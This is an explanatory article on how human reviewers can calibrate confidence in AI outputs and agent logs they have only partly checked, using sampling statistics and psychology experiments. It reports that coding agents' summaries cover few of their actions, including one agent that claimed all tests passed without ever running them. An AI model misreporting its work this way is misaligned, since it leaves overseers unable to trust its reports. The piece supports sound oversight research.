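# How human reviewers calibrate their confidence in AI outputs and logs they examined only in part

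## What does it mean to be well calibrated about something read only in part?

AI systems now draft reports, answer research questions, change computer programs and carry out tasks on the web. A person, here called the reviewer, usually has to decide whether to accept the output, meaning whatever the AI delivers (an answer, a report, code, a decision). Reviewers seldom read all of it. They read a part, form a view of the rest and sign off with some degree of confidence, which they may state or only act on. Psychologists have long studied whether people's confidence matches how often they are right, and auditors and factory inspectors have long judged whole batches from samples. A reviewer of AI work has to judge the whole output from a part and also decide how confident to be in that judgment, usually under a deadline.

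Suppose a company's billing program rounds sales tax wrongly, and an engineer asks an AI agent to fix it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment. This excludes a program that only completes the line of code a person is typing. The engineer's agent takes 40 steps, in which it searches the code, opens files, edits five of them and runs some commands. It then writes a short summary saying that it found the fault, corrected it and ran the tests, and that all the tests passed.

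While the agent works, the software around it keeps a log, which some writers call a trace or a transcript. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the log contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs.

The engineer reads the summary, opens eight of the 40 steps, checks each against the files and finds no errors. How sure she should be depends on which question she is answering.

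- Are the eight steps right?
- Are the other 32 right?
- Is the result right, so that the program now rounds tax as it should?

She read eight of the steps herself and is wrong about them only if she missed something. She is inferring the quality of the other 32 from those eight and a summary, and how reliable that inference is depends a good deal on how she picked the eight. Knowing whether each step was correct also wouldn't tell her whether the result is. An agent may break a file at step 12 and repair it at step 15, so that the log contains a wrong step but the result is fine. It may also take 40 correct steps and still leave half the problem unfixed because it never touched the code that handles refunds.

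The question about the 32 steps could mean whether any one step is right or whether all of them are. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent (in a real log they probably cluster, since later steps build on earlier ones). The chance that all 32 are right is then 0.99^32, or about 72%. She could truthfully report 99% confidence in any one step and 72% confidence in all 32.

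Suppose two reviewers each read the same eight steps of an agent's log and give 80% as their confidence in the whole job. The first is nearly certain of the steps she read but uneasy about the rest. The second didn't really follow the steps he read, but he knows this agent has done well before. She has reason to read more steps, while he has reason to ask someone who knows the billing code, because more reading won't help him much. The single rating hides this difference, and if the program turns out to work, both reviewers get the same credit.

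### Why reviewers stop early

Reading eight steps out of 40 is not especially lazy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that agent runs vary from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps. Forty is on the short side for coding. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found a median of 59 actions in 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible, and only 20% said they log or audit the agent's actions. These percentages are rough because the developers were volunteers describing their own habits.

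Reading also takes up time that the AI was supposed to save. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, experts reported taking an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's version. A reviewer who rejects the draft must then do the task as well. If experts read one draft and redo the task when it falls short, they work at 0.87 times their unaided speed with GPT-4o and 1.12 times with GPT-5. Both models are old now, and better ones reduce the need to redo work, but a better draft does not by itself take less time to read. The problem is worse when the record is cumbersome. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people either put less effort into verifying or spent longer on it than the task itself would have taken.

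*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates the temptation to skip checking with a thought experiment. Two analysts get the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. A manager who measured only time would promote the second analyst, who skipped the check.

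So reviewers rely on substitutes for a full reading. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched an agent at work. Afterwards, many of them spot-checked the code, glanced over the changes, assumed the agent had followed its plan, or accepted the code because it passed tests. There were exceptions, including one developer who approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly what the code did. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so the interviews show that these habits exist among skilled users but provide little evidence of how common they are.

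### What counts as examined

A part of a log or output is examined if the reviewer read it and checked it against evidence. The rest is unexamined, whether the reviewer skimmed it without checking it or never opened it, though skimming gives at least a chance of noticing a glaring error. Coverage is the share that was examined. If an engineer examines eight of a log's 40 steps, her coverage is 20%. If she then skims another 12, her coverage is still 20%, even though she has now been through half the log and may well remember having reviewed half of it.

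Reading the summary adds nothing to coverage either. The agent writes the summary, while the surrounding software records the log as the tool calls happen, and the two can differ badly. The summaries that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained a median of four claims and referred on average to about 9% of the actions in the session. In the billing case, that would be about four of the 40 steps. A language model given only the summary and asked to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match (a human reader might do better, but nobody tested this). A short report has to leave out most steps, but an unsupported claim is a bigger problem for the engineer. In one case they checked by hand, the agent reported that all tests passed, but every command it had run was a text search through the test files, and it had never started the tests.

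A reviewer can also cover much more of the output than of the log. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Some of those actions leave no trace in the code, so a reviewer who read all of the code could still know nothing about them.

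### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence must be expressed as a number before it can be compared with the truth. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people for the probability that a language model's answer was correct, and confidence has the same meaning here. A reviewer is calibrated if the claims to which she gives an 80% probability turn out to be true 80% of the time. One log can't show whether she is calibrated. If she gives a 90% probability that the billing program works and it fails, this may be one of the 10% of cases in which a calibrated reviewer would be wrong.

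Discrimination is how well a reviewer's confidence separates what is right from what is wrong, whatever its average level. Steyvers and colleagues measure it separately from calibration. Their "calibration gap" is the difference between people and the model in how closely confidence tracks the model's accuracy, and their "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well each tells correct answers from incorrect ones. Their participants judged short answers that they could read in full. With a log, a reviewer can discriminate well in one part and poorly in another.

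The usual way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability that part $i$ is right, and $o_i$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Suppose seven of an output's ten parts are right. A reviewer who says 90% about every part is off by 0.1 seven times and by 0.9 three times, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Saying 70% about every part gives (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, the lowest possible score when every part gets the same probability. The extra 0.04 comes from overconfidence, because 90% is 0.2 above the true share of right parts, and 0.2 squared is 0.04.

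The reviewer who says 70% throughout is perfectly calibrated but can't help someone who wants to know which three parts are wrong. Another reviewer says 100% about five parts, all of which are right, and 40% about the other five, two of which are right. Her average confidence is still 70% and she is still calibrated, but she scores 0.12, and the improvement comes entirely from discrimination. She can also tell a colleague where to look next, which is probably more useful than the right average to someone with time to open only a few more steps.

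Averages can hide the difference between examined and unexamined steps in the same way. Suppose the engineer gives each of the 40 steps an 80% chance of being right, and 32 of them are. Overall, she is perfectly calibrated. But if all eight of the steps she examined were right, and only 24 of the 32 she did not examine, then her confidence was 20 points too low on the examined steps and 5 points too high on the unexamined ones, and the two errors cancelled. To assess her confidence in the unexamined steps, one has to score them separately.

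Confidence is also different from what she does with it. Over-reliance, for Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, is an act and not a feeling. Their definition takes in unwise delegation as well, but in review the core of it is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. If the tax fix is faulty and the engineer accepts it, she has over-relied, even if she privately gave it 60%. If the fix is sound she has not, however little she looked at. (How often people over-rely after a check is a matter for experiment.)

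One possible cause is automation bias, a tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and to search too little for evidence against it. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of it in developers working with unfamiliar software libraries, who trusted the agent because they had no means of judging it. But Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on AI to save time or effort, so accepting one bad output doesn't prove bias. The distinction has some legal relevance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes the providers of high-risk systems responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, while the organisations that use the systems choose and assign the overseers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) compares this arrangement with the psychological evidence on what causes the bias.

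### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A reviewer's confidence about the steps she examined should depend on how well she can find errors in them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among a lot of harmless material and may miss them because of a poor display, too little time or wandering attention. Her detection rate is the share of errors she finds, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct items she calls wrong. Measuring her performance requires both, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%.

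Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's performance when most outputs are right. If five of 100 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who accepts all 100 without opening one is right 95% of the time but has a detection rate of zero. A careful reviewer who catches four of the five errors and wrongly rejects five good outputs is right only 94% of the time.

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a program that flags whether an agent in a real log verified its own work. In 75 of 81 human labels the answer was no, so a program that always answered "no" would have matched 93% of them. The actual program's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.29. Two annotators who labeled randomly drawn logs without seeing any earlier labels also agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.29. If careful readers disagree that much about whether a log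 contains a check, there is some reason to doubt a reviewer's confidence even in the steps she did read.

In a partial review, the detection rate applies only to what the reviewer examined. Suppose the engineer catches 80% of the errors in the steps she checks. She checked eight of the log's 40 steps, or 20%, so if she picked them at random, she can expect to catch 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of all the errors in the log. Finding no errors would be good evidence about those eight steps but much weaker evidence about the other 32. The confidence her check supports depends on both how much of the log she checked and how likely she is to miss errors in the steps she checks.

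## How much should a clean partial check raise confidence in the rest?

A clean check is a check of some parts that finds no errors. When the engineer with the billing program finds nothing wrong in eight of the 40 steps, she has some reason to be more confident in the other 32, because the same agent produced all of them while working on the same task. If she had found three errors in the eight, she would rightly have expected more errors in the rest, so finding none should raise her confidence at least a little.

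A reviewer can reasonably become more confident about parts she hasn't read, but only as far as her check supports. That limit is her warranted confidence, which depends on what she read, how she chose it and how well she detects errors. Her excess confidence is her stated confidence minus her warranted confidence. If she says 85% and the check supports 60%, her excess confidence is 25 percentage points. Measuring it requires a figure for warranted confidence, which she can calculate using probability theory if she states her assumptions.

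### A report of 100 claims

Suppose an AI writes a report containing 100 claims. A reviewer checks a random 20 of them against the evidence and finds none false. Assume for now that she would have recognized any false claim, and that before checking she considered every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this starting belief a uniform prior. It is pessimistic, since it means she expected half the claims to be false, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

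If each claim has a chance θ of being false, the chance that 20 random claims are all correct is (1 − θ)^20. This is 82% if the error rate is 1%, 12% if it is 10%, and about one in a million if it is 50%. A clean check therefore nearly rules out very high error rates, but does little to help a reviewer distinguish a 1% error rate from zero.

She doesn't know θ, so she has to average over all its possible values. For *n* claims, the average chance that all are right is

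$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^n \, d\theta = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With a uniform prior on the error rate, the chance that every claim is right is 1/21 for 20 claims and 1/22 for 21 claims. If the first 20 are right, the chance that the next one is also right is therefore (1/22) ÷ (1/21), or 21/22. The expected error rate of the unchecked claims has fallen from 50% to 1/22, about 4.5%. In general, after *n* claims have been checked and all found right, the chance that the next is right is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This formula is Laplace's rule of succession, and *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces its history back to 1774. Statisticians call the underlying model beta-binomial because the number of errors follows a binomial distribution and the unknown error rate follows a beta distribution. The uniform prior is a simple case of the beta distribution.

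The same division gives the chance that the whole report is right after a clean check. The average chance that all 100 claims are right is 1/101, so the chance that the other 80 are right, given that the first 20 were, is (1/101)/(1/21) = 21/101, or about 21%. Before the check, the chance that those 80 were right was 1/81, or about 1.2%. The check raises this chance about 17-fold, but the odds are still almost four to one that the report contains a false claim.

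Each claim can be probably right while the whole set probably contains an error, because small risks add up, as with the engineer's 32 unread steps. Each of the 80 unchecked claims is 95.5% likely to be right, so the reviewer should expect between three and four to be false. The chance that all 80 are right is 21%. Multiplying 21/22 by itself 80 times gives only 2.4%, which is too low because it treats the error rate as known. The true rate may be close to zero, in which case all 80 claims may well be right, and this possibility accounts for most of the 21%.

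In this example, a reviewer who says after the 20 checks that she is 95% sure of any one unread claim has no excess confidence. If she says the same checks make her 95% sure that the whole report is right, her excess confidence is 74 points.

The gap widens as the unread part grows. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who worked out in 1847 that if 100 instances have all agreed and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing. The chance that all the rest agree is exactly one half when the number still to come is one more than the number already seen, so after 20 clean claims, our reviewer has even odds that another 21 are all correct.

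### An upper limit on the error rate

One may well object to the uniform prior, since few people would think a 90% error rate as likely as a 1% one. Frequentist statistics avoids the prior by asking which error rates would make a clean check very surprising. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the answer for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The 95% upper limit is the error rate π at which a clean sample of *n* would turn up only 5% of the time:

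$$(1-\pi)^n = 0.05, \qquad \pi = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 checked claims with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 13.9%. The rule of three, a popular shortcut, approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of checks. It gives 15% here and is closer to the exact figure for samples above about 30.

The 13.9% is an upper limit, so it doesn't conflict with the expected error rate of 4.5%. The 95% describes the method, which would set the limit too low in at most 5% of cases. It isn't the probability that this report's error rate is below the limit. In a report of exactly 100 claims, a random draw of 20 would miss every false claim 5.7% of the time if 12 were false, and 4.4% of the time if 13 were. So a clean check of 20 claims can't rule out, at the 95% level, that 12 of the 80 unread claims are false.

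Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from a small clean sample that a treatment is harmless. Showing that an AI gets fewer than 1% of its claims wrong takes about 300 random checks without an error. Lijo applies the same calculation to whole drafts. In his example, checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty, and showing that an AI has reached that level takes 352 audited drafts, all clean.

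### When the reviewer misses errors

Veterinary epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use a sample of cattle to show that a herd or a country is free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, list three assumptions behind the simple calculation: the test is perfect, all animals are equally likely to be infected, and all are equally likely to be tested. They say these assumptions usually fail. All three have counterparts in the review of AI work.

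Suppose the reviewer recognizes only half of the false claims she checks. A check now reveals an error only if the claim is false and she notices, so the chance of finding nothing in 20 checks is (1 − θ/2)^20. Her clean checks support an expected rate of 4.5% for errors she would notice. The expected rate for all errors is twice that, about 9%, and the 95% upper limit also doubles, to nearly 28%.

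Her confidence in the claims she checked should fall too. Using the same averages, she should expect about one of the 20 claims she passed and about seven of the 80 she didn't open to be false. The chance that all 100 are right drops from 21% to 10%.

If a small batch contains a given number of errors, a reviewer can calculate the exact chance that a partial check finds none of them. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* uses a formula by Cameron and Baldock that accounts for both the chance that the sample leaves out the infected animals and the chance that the test misses an infected animal. In one of its examples, three salamanders in a consignment of 100 are infected. If an inspector swabs 20 at random, the chance of finding no infection is 51% with a perfect test and 73% with a test that detects half of the infected animals. The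 same figures apply when a reviewer checks 20 of 100 claims at random and three of the 100 are false.

These calculations assume that the reviewer misses errors at random. If she can't recognize a certain kind of error at all, such as a misreading of a source in a language she doesn't know, a clean check is no evidence about errors of that kind, however many claims she reads. She also can't learn her detection rate from a clean check, because the result would be the same if she had overlooked errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing medical evidence, therefore recommends asking of any trial that reports no side effects how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

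### When errors come in clusters

Suppose the AI took its 100 claims from four sources, 25 from each, and that each source's claims are all right if the source is sound and all wrong if it isn't. The reviewer checks 20 claims and finds no error, but all 20 come from the same source.

She has read 20 claims but has made only one observation, that one source is sound. She can rely on the remaining five claims from that source without opening them. For the other three sources, the rule of succession applies with one observation. If she began by considering every rate of unsound sources equally likely, the chance that the other three are all sound has risen from 1/4 to 2/5. If she had instead checked one claim from each source, four checks would have shown whether all 100 claims were sound. When errors cluster by source, a reviewer can learn more from a few checks spread across sources than from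 many checks within one.

Most reports fall somewhere in between, because a good source can be misquoted and a bad one can be right by accident. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the usual correction, the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (b-1)\rho$$

Here *b* is the number of items drawn from each cluster, and ρ measures how alike items in the same cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of checks by *D* gives a rough effective sample size. With 20 claims from one source and ρ = 1, *D* is 20 and the check counts as one observation. With ρ = 0.2, *D* is 4.8 and the 20 checks are worth about four, so even moderate clustering can remove most of a check's value. Statisticians developed the correction for estimating percentages, not for samples with no errors, so it is only a guide here.

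### Which parts the reviewer reads

A random draw gives every claim the same chance of being checked, so the result carries over to the claims outside the sample. A reviewer who reads the first 20 claims and stops has to assume that the beginning resembles the rest. If errors are three times as common later on, the expected error rate of the unread claims is about 14% instead of 4.5%. If the beginning has nothing to do with the rest, the expected rate stays at 50%. She can't tell from the first 20 claims which case applies, but checking a small random sample of the rest would help.

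Uneven selection can also help the reviewer, but only if she correctly judges where the risk lies. Meletis and colleagues describe risk-based sampling, in which inspectors concentrate on the animals most likely to be infected. If the reviewer checks the 20 claims most likely to be wrong, and the others are a third as likely to be wrong, a clean check lowers the expected error rate of the unchecked claims to about 1.5%.

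A reviewer can't infer anything about the unread claims from a clean partial check if whoever makes the errors can predict what she will read. Suppose somebody knows that she always checks the first 20 claims and hides five false ones further down. The report is certain to pass, but an honest report would pass too, so she learns nothing about the other 80 claims. If she instead draws 20 at random after the report is finished, she misses all five only 32% of the time. Predictable checks can mislead her even without deception, because a writer who knows that managers read only the first page will take more care over it.

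A part chosen for its position is sometimes better evidence than a random one, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose an engineer skips the middle of a log, gives it a 50% chance of being sound, and checks only the last few steps. If a sound middle leads to a sound ending 90% of the time and a faulty middle does so only 10% of the time, then a sound ending raises her confidence in the middle to 90%. The ending could be this informative if, for instance, the final figure matched a total she already knew from the company's accounts, since wrong steps would rarely produce that total by luck.

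If a faulty middle would still produce a sound ending 60% of the time, her confidence rises only to 60%. The billing program is closer to this case if its tests don't cover refunds, because an agent can break the refund code and still pass every test. Agents also sometimes repair their own mistakes, so a sound ending is better evidence about the result than about each step.

### What the reviewer believed beforehand

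The calculations so far mostly start from a uniform prior, and the conclusion about the whole report depends heavily on that choice. A uniform prior gives no special weight to the possibility that there are no errors. Wagenmakers and colleagues write that Harold Jeffreys, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, complained in 1939 that the low confidence this prior gives to general laws "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) credits Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys with the idea of giving a general law some probability of its own, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane with turning that idea into a concrete formula in 1932.

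Haldane's approach, applied to the report, might assign a 50% chance that the AI makes no errors at all and otherwise treat every error rate as equally likely. A clean check of 20 claims is certain if the AI makes no errors and has an average probability of 1/21 otherwise, so it raises the probability that the AI makes no errors from 1/2 to 21/22. Adding the small chance that the AI does make errors but made none in the other 80 claims brings the probability that the whole report is correct to 96%, compared with 21% under the uniform prior.

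The table gives the chance that the other 80 claims are all right under five starting beliefs, assuming a random draw and perfect detection.

| Belief before the check | Before the check | After 20 clean claims |
|---|---|---|
| Every error rate is equally likely | 1.2% | 21% |
| 50% chance of an AI that makes no errors; otherwise every error rate is equally likely | 51% | 96% |
| 50% chance of a report without errors; otherwise exactly two of the 100 claims are false | 52% | 61% |
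| Earlier checks of similar claims by the same AI found four false in 200 | 18% | 21% |
| The AI is known to get 5% of claims wrong, independently of each other | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The 96% is high partly because the alternative is easy to rule out. Most error rates in a uniform prior would have put several false claims into a sample of 20. If the realistic alternative is a report with two false claims, a sample of 20 will contain neither 64% of the time, so a clean check does little to exclude it. AI reports that people find worth checking are probably closer to this case than to one with half its claims false.

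Other knowledge can lower the figures from the rule of succession, although De Morgan thought it could only raise them. In the last row of the table, a reviewer who already knows that the AI errs on 5% of its claims should put the chance that the remaining 80 are all right at 1.7%, both before and after the check, because the check gives her no new information about them. The check also adds less when the AI has a good record, as the row with 200 earlier claims shows, so her confidence in such cases should come mainly from the record.

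Haldane could justify his prior. In his example, described by Etz and Wagenmakers, the plant *Primula sinensis* has 12 pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in 11 out of 12 cases. Haldane therefore gave that possibility a probability of 11/12 before looking at any seedlings. A reviewer who wants to start from a 50% chance that a report is free of errors needs comparable evidence, such as a count of how many of the AI's earlier reports had no errors when fully checked.

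### Longer outputs, the same number of checks

An AI can easily write a report eight times as long, but the reviewer may still have time for only five checks. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, analyze this problem. In their model, an output contains *n* claims and a reviewer checks *b* of them at random. The output is either reliable, with no false or unsupported claims, or unreliable, with *f* of them. A reliable output always passes. An unreliable one passes if the sample happens to miss every bad claim, which has the probability

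$$q = \binom{n-f}{b} \Big/ \binom{n}{b}$$

If *p* is the probability before the check that the output is reliable, then the probability after it has passed is

$$\mathrm{PVP} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

They call this the Predictive Value of Pass. It is the warranted confidence in the whole output if the assumptions hold. They prove that, with *b* and *f* fixed, it never rises as *n* grows, because the bad claims make up a smaller share of the output and a small sample misses them more often.

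To test the model, Bańka and Chudziak built artificial outputs from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims labeled according to whether text and tables support them, and repeated the main test on FEVER, which uses text only. For each setting, they assembled 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable outputs and simulated 20 random checks of each, with the labels standing in for a reviewer who never errs. They set *p* at 50%. With five claims checked and two bad claims in each unreliable output, unreliable outputs of 10 claims passed 22% of the time, and a pass raised confidence from 50% to 82%. Unreliable outputs of 80 claims passed 88% of the time, and a pass raised confidence only to 53%. The share of all outputs that passed rose from 61% at 10 claims to 94% at 80, so a manager who watched only the pass rate would have thought that quality was improving.

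More checks raise confidence, but slowly. When unreliable outputs had five bad claims out of 80, going from three checks to ten raised the chance that an output that passed was reliable from 55% to 67%. If unreliable outputs have two bad claims, the authors calculate that reaching 80% takes five checks for an output of 10 claims but 40 for an output of 80. Reaching 90% takes seven and 53. They recommend that organizations either increase checks in line with output length or limit the length. The confidence needed depends on the stakes. If accepting an unreliable output does four times as much harm as accepting a reliable one does good, acceptance makes sense only at 80% or above, so five clean checks would justify accepting the output of 10 claims but not the one of 80.

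The decline depends on the number of bad claims staying the same as the output grows. When that number grew with length, at 20% of all claims, the value of a pass fell only from 82% to 76%. In the paper's analysis, the check is least informative for outputs that are almost entirely right, and such an output may still be good enough for some uses. For example, suppose an output has 80 claims, and an unreliable one would contain two bad claims. After five claims check out, confidence in the whole output is only 53%, but any single unread claim is nearly 99% likely to be right.

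The simulations closely match the formula, but this is expected because both assume random selection, perfect detection and a fixed number of errors. The study used no human reviewers or real AI-written reports, so it can't show how often real outputs contain a few hidden errors or how people respond when a check finds no errors.

Keeping *p* at 50% for every length is also questionable, because a longer output contains more claims that could be false. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, an output of 10 claims has a 90% chance of being free of errors, and an output of 80 claims has a 45% chance. Checking five claims in the longer output and finding no errors raises its chance from 45% to 47%.

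## Do people become too sure of what they have not seen?

Finding no errors in five of an output's 80 claims should, statistically, barely change a reviewer's confidence in the whole output. People don't work this out in their heads, and psychologists have studied how people judge instead, mostly in experiments about school policies, court cases and coins. Participants often, but not always, made too little allowance for what they hadn't seen. Some of these experiments resemble a review much more than others.

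An engineer who has read eight of a log's 40 steps could become too sure of the other 32 in two ways. She may neglect them, stating her confidence without thinking about them, or she may extrapolate, assuming that they resemble the eight she read. Reminding her of the 32 steps should help if she neglected them. It won't do much if she is extrapolating, because she already has them in mind, and extrapolating may not even be a mistake.

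### Reading half of the arguments

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people in the United States to advise a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay separate and hope for rain, or merge with another school, which carried its own risks. A control group of 252 read an article with three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Another 503 read only the neutral point and the arguments for merging, and 506 read only the neutral point and the arguments for staying separate. Nothing in the shorter articles indicated that there were other arguments.

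Participants then rated whether the information was sufficient, relevant, believable, important and trustworthy. The average rating was about 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the estimated difference between people who had read everything (the control group) and people who had read about half was 0.00, give or take 0.02. All three groups also felt about equally competent to decide, at 0.80 or 0.81. But their advice differed widely: 55% of the control group recommended merging, and that share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the case for merging and 32 points lower among people who had read only the case against it.

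People with half the information were also more confident that their recommendation was the smartest action, averaging 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 in the control group. They expected most people to agree with them. Those who had read only the case for staying separate, most of whom chose separation, guessed on average that 65% of others would make the same choice. Only 45% of the control group favored separation.

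About half of the partly informed participants then read the missing arguments. Their average confidence fell from 71 to 67, and roughly a third of them changed their recommendation. Of everyone who read the missing arguments, 52% now recommended merging, close to the control group's 55%. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that people would stick with their first opinion, but the result suggests that people will use the missing arguments if they get them.

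The partly informed participants may not have reasoned badly. If a reader takes an article to be a fair summary, three arguments on one side and none on the other are a good reason to be confident. The participants were wrong about how the writer had chosen the arguments, but they had no way to find that out. They also didn't claim to know everything, since all groups, on average, put themselves about halfway up a scale of whether they still had questions. The school's problem has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show how much of anyone's confidence was excessive.

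Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may find the result obvious for this reason, and reply that people in real life often can't tell what is missing either. That is true of some reviews. An engineer who reads only an agent's summary may have no sign that it leaves out the refund code. But an engineer who opens eight steps of a log can see that there are 32 more, so the experiment is weaker evidence about her. The experiment also used only one made-up scenario, about which participants had no prior opinions. The same team got similar results in an earlier experiment, but that one also asked about merging two schools.

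### Knowing that half is missing

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) studied people who knew exactly what kind of information they lacked. In the first experiment, 137 students read about six legal disputes. Some, the "jurors", read a neutral background and both sides' arguments, then voted. The others read the background alone or with one side's arguments, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. They were reminded at each case that the jurors had read more than they had. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background, so a participant could largely have worked out what the other side would say.

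The one-sided arguments still swayed the people who read them. Those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 among those who had read only the defendant's. Jurors, who predicted each other's votes, gave a figure of 11.3.

Everybody also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes, so a narrower range meant more confidence. People who had read one side gave ranges 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for jurors, who had read both. The people who had read one side were more confident but no more accurate. Those who read only the plaintiff's side missed the true share of votes by 22 percentage points on average, while those who read only the defendant's side or both sides missed by 18. In another experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors arguing two of the cases for about four minutes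 a side. Their ranges were 7.9 votes wide after one side and 8.6 after both. Their predictions missed by an average of 24 points after one side and 22 after both, a difference that could be due to chance.

The ranges differ by less than one vote, so they don't show that hearing only one side makes people far more confident. But the people who heard only one side should have given wider ranges, because they had to guess what the other side would argue as well as how jurors would vote.

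Brenner and colleagues think that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the available information is. Arguments from one side form a coherent story, while arguments from both sides contradict each other. They contrast their result with a 1965 study by Oskamp, in which people grew more confident but about equally accurate as they received more information that mostly agreed with what they already had. If the same is true of reviewers, an engineer who read eight steps that fit together and matched the summary could become quite sure of a log. If she read on and found a step that contradicted the summary, she would become less confident, even though she would know more.

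Another experiment helps to separate neglect from other explanations. All 149 participants read one side of each of two cases, but half of them first rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger. This rating cut the gap between the plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. Participants rated the unseen arguments at 2.8 on average, on a five-point scale where 3 meant equally strong, so they hardly underestimated the missing side when asked. The other group's gap was probably larger because they hadn't thought much about the missing side.

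Of the participants who made the rating, 60% said they would be more confident after seeing both sides, 15% expected no change and 25% thought they would be less confident. Most people seem to accept that missing information should lower confidence, even though the ranges participants gave in the earlier experiments did not reflect this. The experiment with the rating shows that thinking about the other side made predictions less biased. Brenner and colleagues give no ranges for that experiment, so it does not show whether confidence also became more accurate.

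These participants were more like reviewers than the readers of the school article were, because they knew that something was missing. But in a lawsuit the missing arguments are bound to favor the other side, whereas the unread steps of a log come from the same agent doing the same job. The closest parallel in AI review is probably a reviewer who has read only the agent's own account of its work and hasn't looked for evidence against it.

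### Small clean samples and large mixed ones

*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) offers a more general explanation. It distinguishes the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how much of it there is or how credible it is). A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight. Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1992) summarizes the claim that people focus on strength and give too little regard to weight, so they are overconfident when strength is high and weight is low, and underconfident in the opposite case.

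An earlier manuscript of the paper, included in Tversky (1990), *Decision Under Conflict*, describes the clearest test. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that landed on one side three times out of five, but they didn't know which side. They saw the results of various numbers of spins and stated the probability that the coin favored heads, with a $20 prize for the most accurate answers.

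If heads and tails are equally likely to be the favored side at the start, the correct answer depends only on how many more heads than tails there are:

$$\frac{P(\text{favors heads})}{P(\text{favors tails})} = \left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^{h-t}$$

Here *h* is the number of heads and *t* the number of tails. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in 17 both give three more heads than tails, so they support the same conclusion equally well, but the students' median answers for the two cases were very different.

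| Result | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 3 spins | 77% | 85% |
| 5 heads in 5 spins | 88% | 92.5% |
| 10 heads in 17 spins | 77% | 59.5% |
| 19 heads in 33 spins | 88% | 60% |

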